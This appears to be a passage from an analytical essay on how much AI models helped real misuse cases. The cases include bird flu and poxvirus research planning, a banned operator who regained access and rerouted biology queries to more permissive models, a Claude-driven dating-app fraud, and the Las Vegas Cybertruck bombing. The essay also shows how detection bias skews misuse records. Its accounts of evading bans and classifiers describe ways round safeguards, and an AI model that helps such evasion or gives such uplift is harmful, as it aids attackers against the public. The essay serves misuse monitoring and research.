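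Anthropic's ban on the accounts cut off further advice, but the group kept the simulation toolkit it had already built, which runs without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

Message counts predict uplift poorly in the biological cases. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic judges that Claude mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited. Anthropic's classifiers had restricted the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology.

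Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. That hour with a strong model may have saved the user more work than the bird flu researcher saved in weeks with a weak one, although nobody measured either saving. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

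The poxvirus application came through an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. A monitor that treated the account as one person would have attributed an implausible number of unrelated projects to a single scientist and overestimated how much help any one customer had received.

A third biological case is one of the few that show how long a ban lasted. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and he regained access within days. He also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and his test of the new system counted any biology question that reached Claude as a failure. The safeguards worked on Claude's own answers, but how much they hindered the platform's users depended on how good the other models were.

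The dating apps fit the pattern of mass fraud, in which the gain rises with the number of messages. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. That is an average of at most 94 messages per user, and about two messages per second overall. The operators wrote instructions for the characters but typed none of the conversations, so they wrote very few queries themselves.

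### One hour in Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025, a soldier named Matthew Livelsberger blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven bystanders. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT a long list of questions over about an hour. He did so on 27 December, the day before he rented the vehicle, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. He therefore spent less than 1% of the five days from first query to attack using the model.

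Police and OpenAI described the model's role differently. The sheriff, quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), knew of no earlier US case in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. Tom's Hardware says some of the answers were crucial to the planning. In a statement carried by Techyes, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal acts.

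Both descriptions can be true, because public information still takes time to find. If searching would have taken him five hours, the model saved him four hours out of five days. He also seems to have had a plan before he asked. Scripps News reports that he bought firearms the day he asked the questions and that he had first meant to attack a different place. These accounts don't show that he would have failed without the model.

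Banning him at the end of that hour would have been too late to keep any answers from him, but warning the police then would have given them almost five days to find him. NBC News' *Driver in Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion used ChatGPT to plan blast* reports that officials in Las Vegas and New York said they had no system for AI companies to alert them to such questions. OpenAI did not say in its statement that it had noticed the questions before the explosion.

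### The cases nobody recorded

Public cases are a small fraction of even the misuse that developers catch. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 but has described only a few of the operations in detail. Those few probably involved more skill and persistence than the rest.

Developers are also more likely to detect long misuse projects than short ones. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of catching a misuser on any given day, and that half of all projects last three days and half last sixty. The developer would catch about 6% of the short projects and 70% of the long ones, so 92% of the cases in its files would be long. Anyone relying on those files would conclude that misuse typically takes about two months and that there is usually time to respond.

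A recorded duration may also be shorter than the time an attacker needs, because a ban can end a project before the attacker finishes. The bird flu research was in its early phases when Anthropic found it, so several weeks is only a lower limit for that project. The Las Vegas and Mexican attackers went on to cause harm, so their times are more informative.

Each developer sees only the requests sent to its own models. Anthropic could see what the attackers in the Mexican case typed to Claude but not what they asked GPT-4.1, and it cannot see biology questions that a platform sends to a rival. Counts from one company therefore understate the total help an attacker receives. However, the figure of 1,000 prompts in the Mexican case includes an unknown number of refusals and repeated requests.

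The most serious gap in these records is the lack of a baseline. Anthropic says it tries to measure uplift in the speed, scale and depth of attacks, and it judges that some of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. Its analysts' opinion is informed, but they could not observe the same attackers working without a model. The attacks used familiar techniques, and ShinyHunters was known for large-scale data theft, so its affiliates might have taken over that cloud system without a model, though more slowly.
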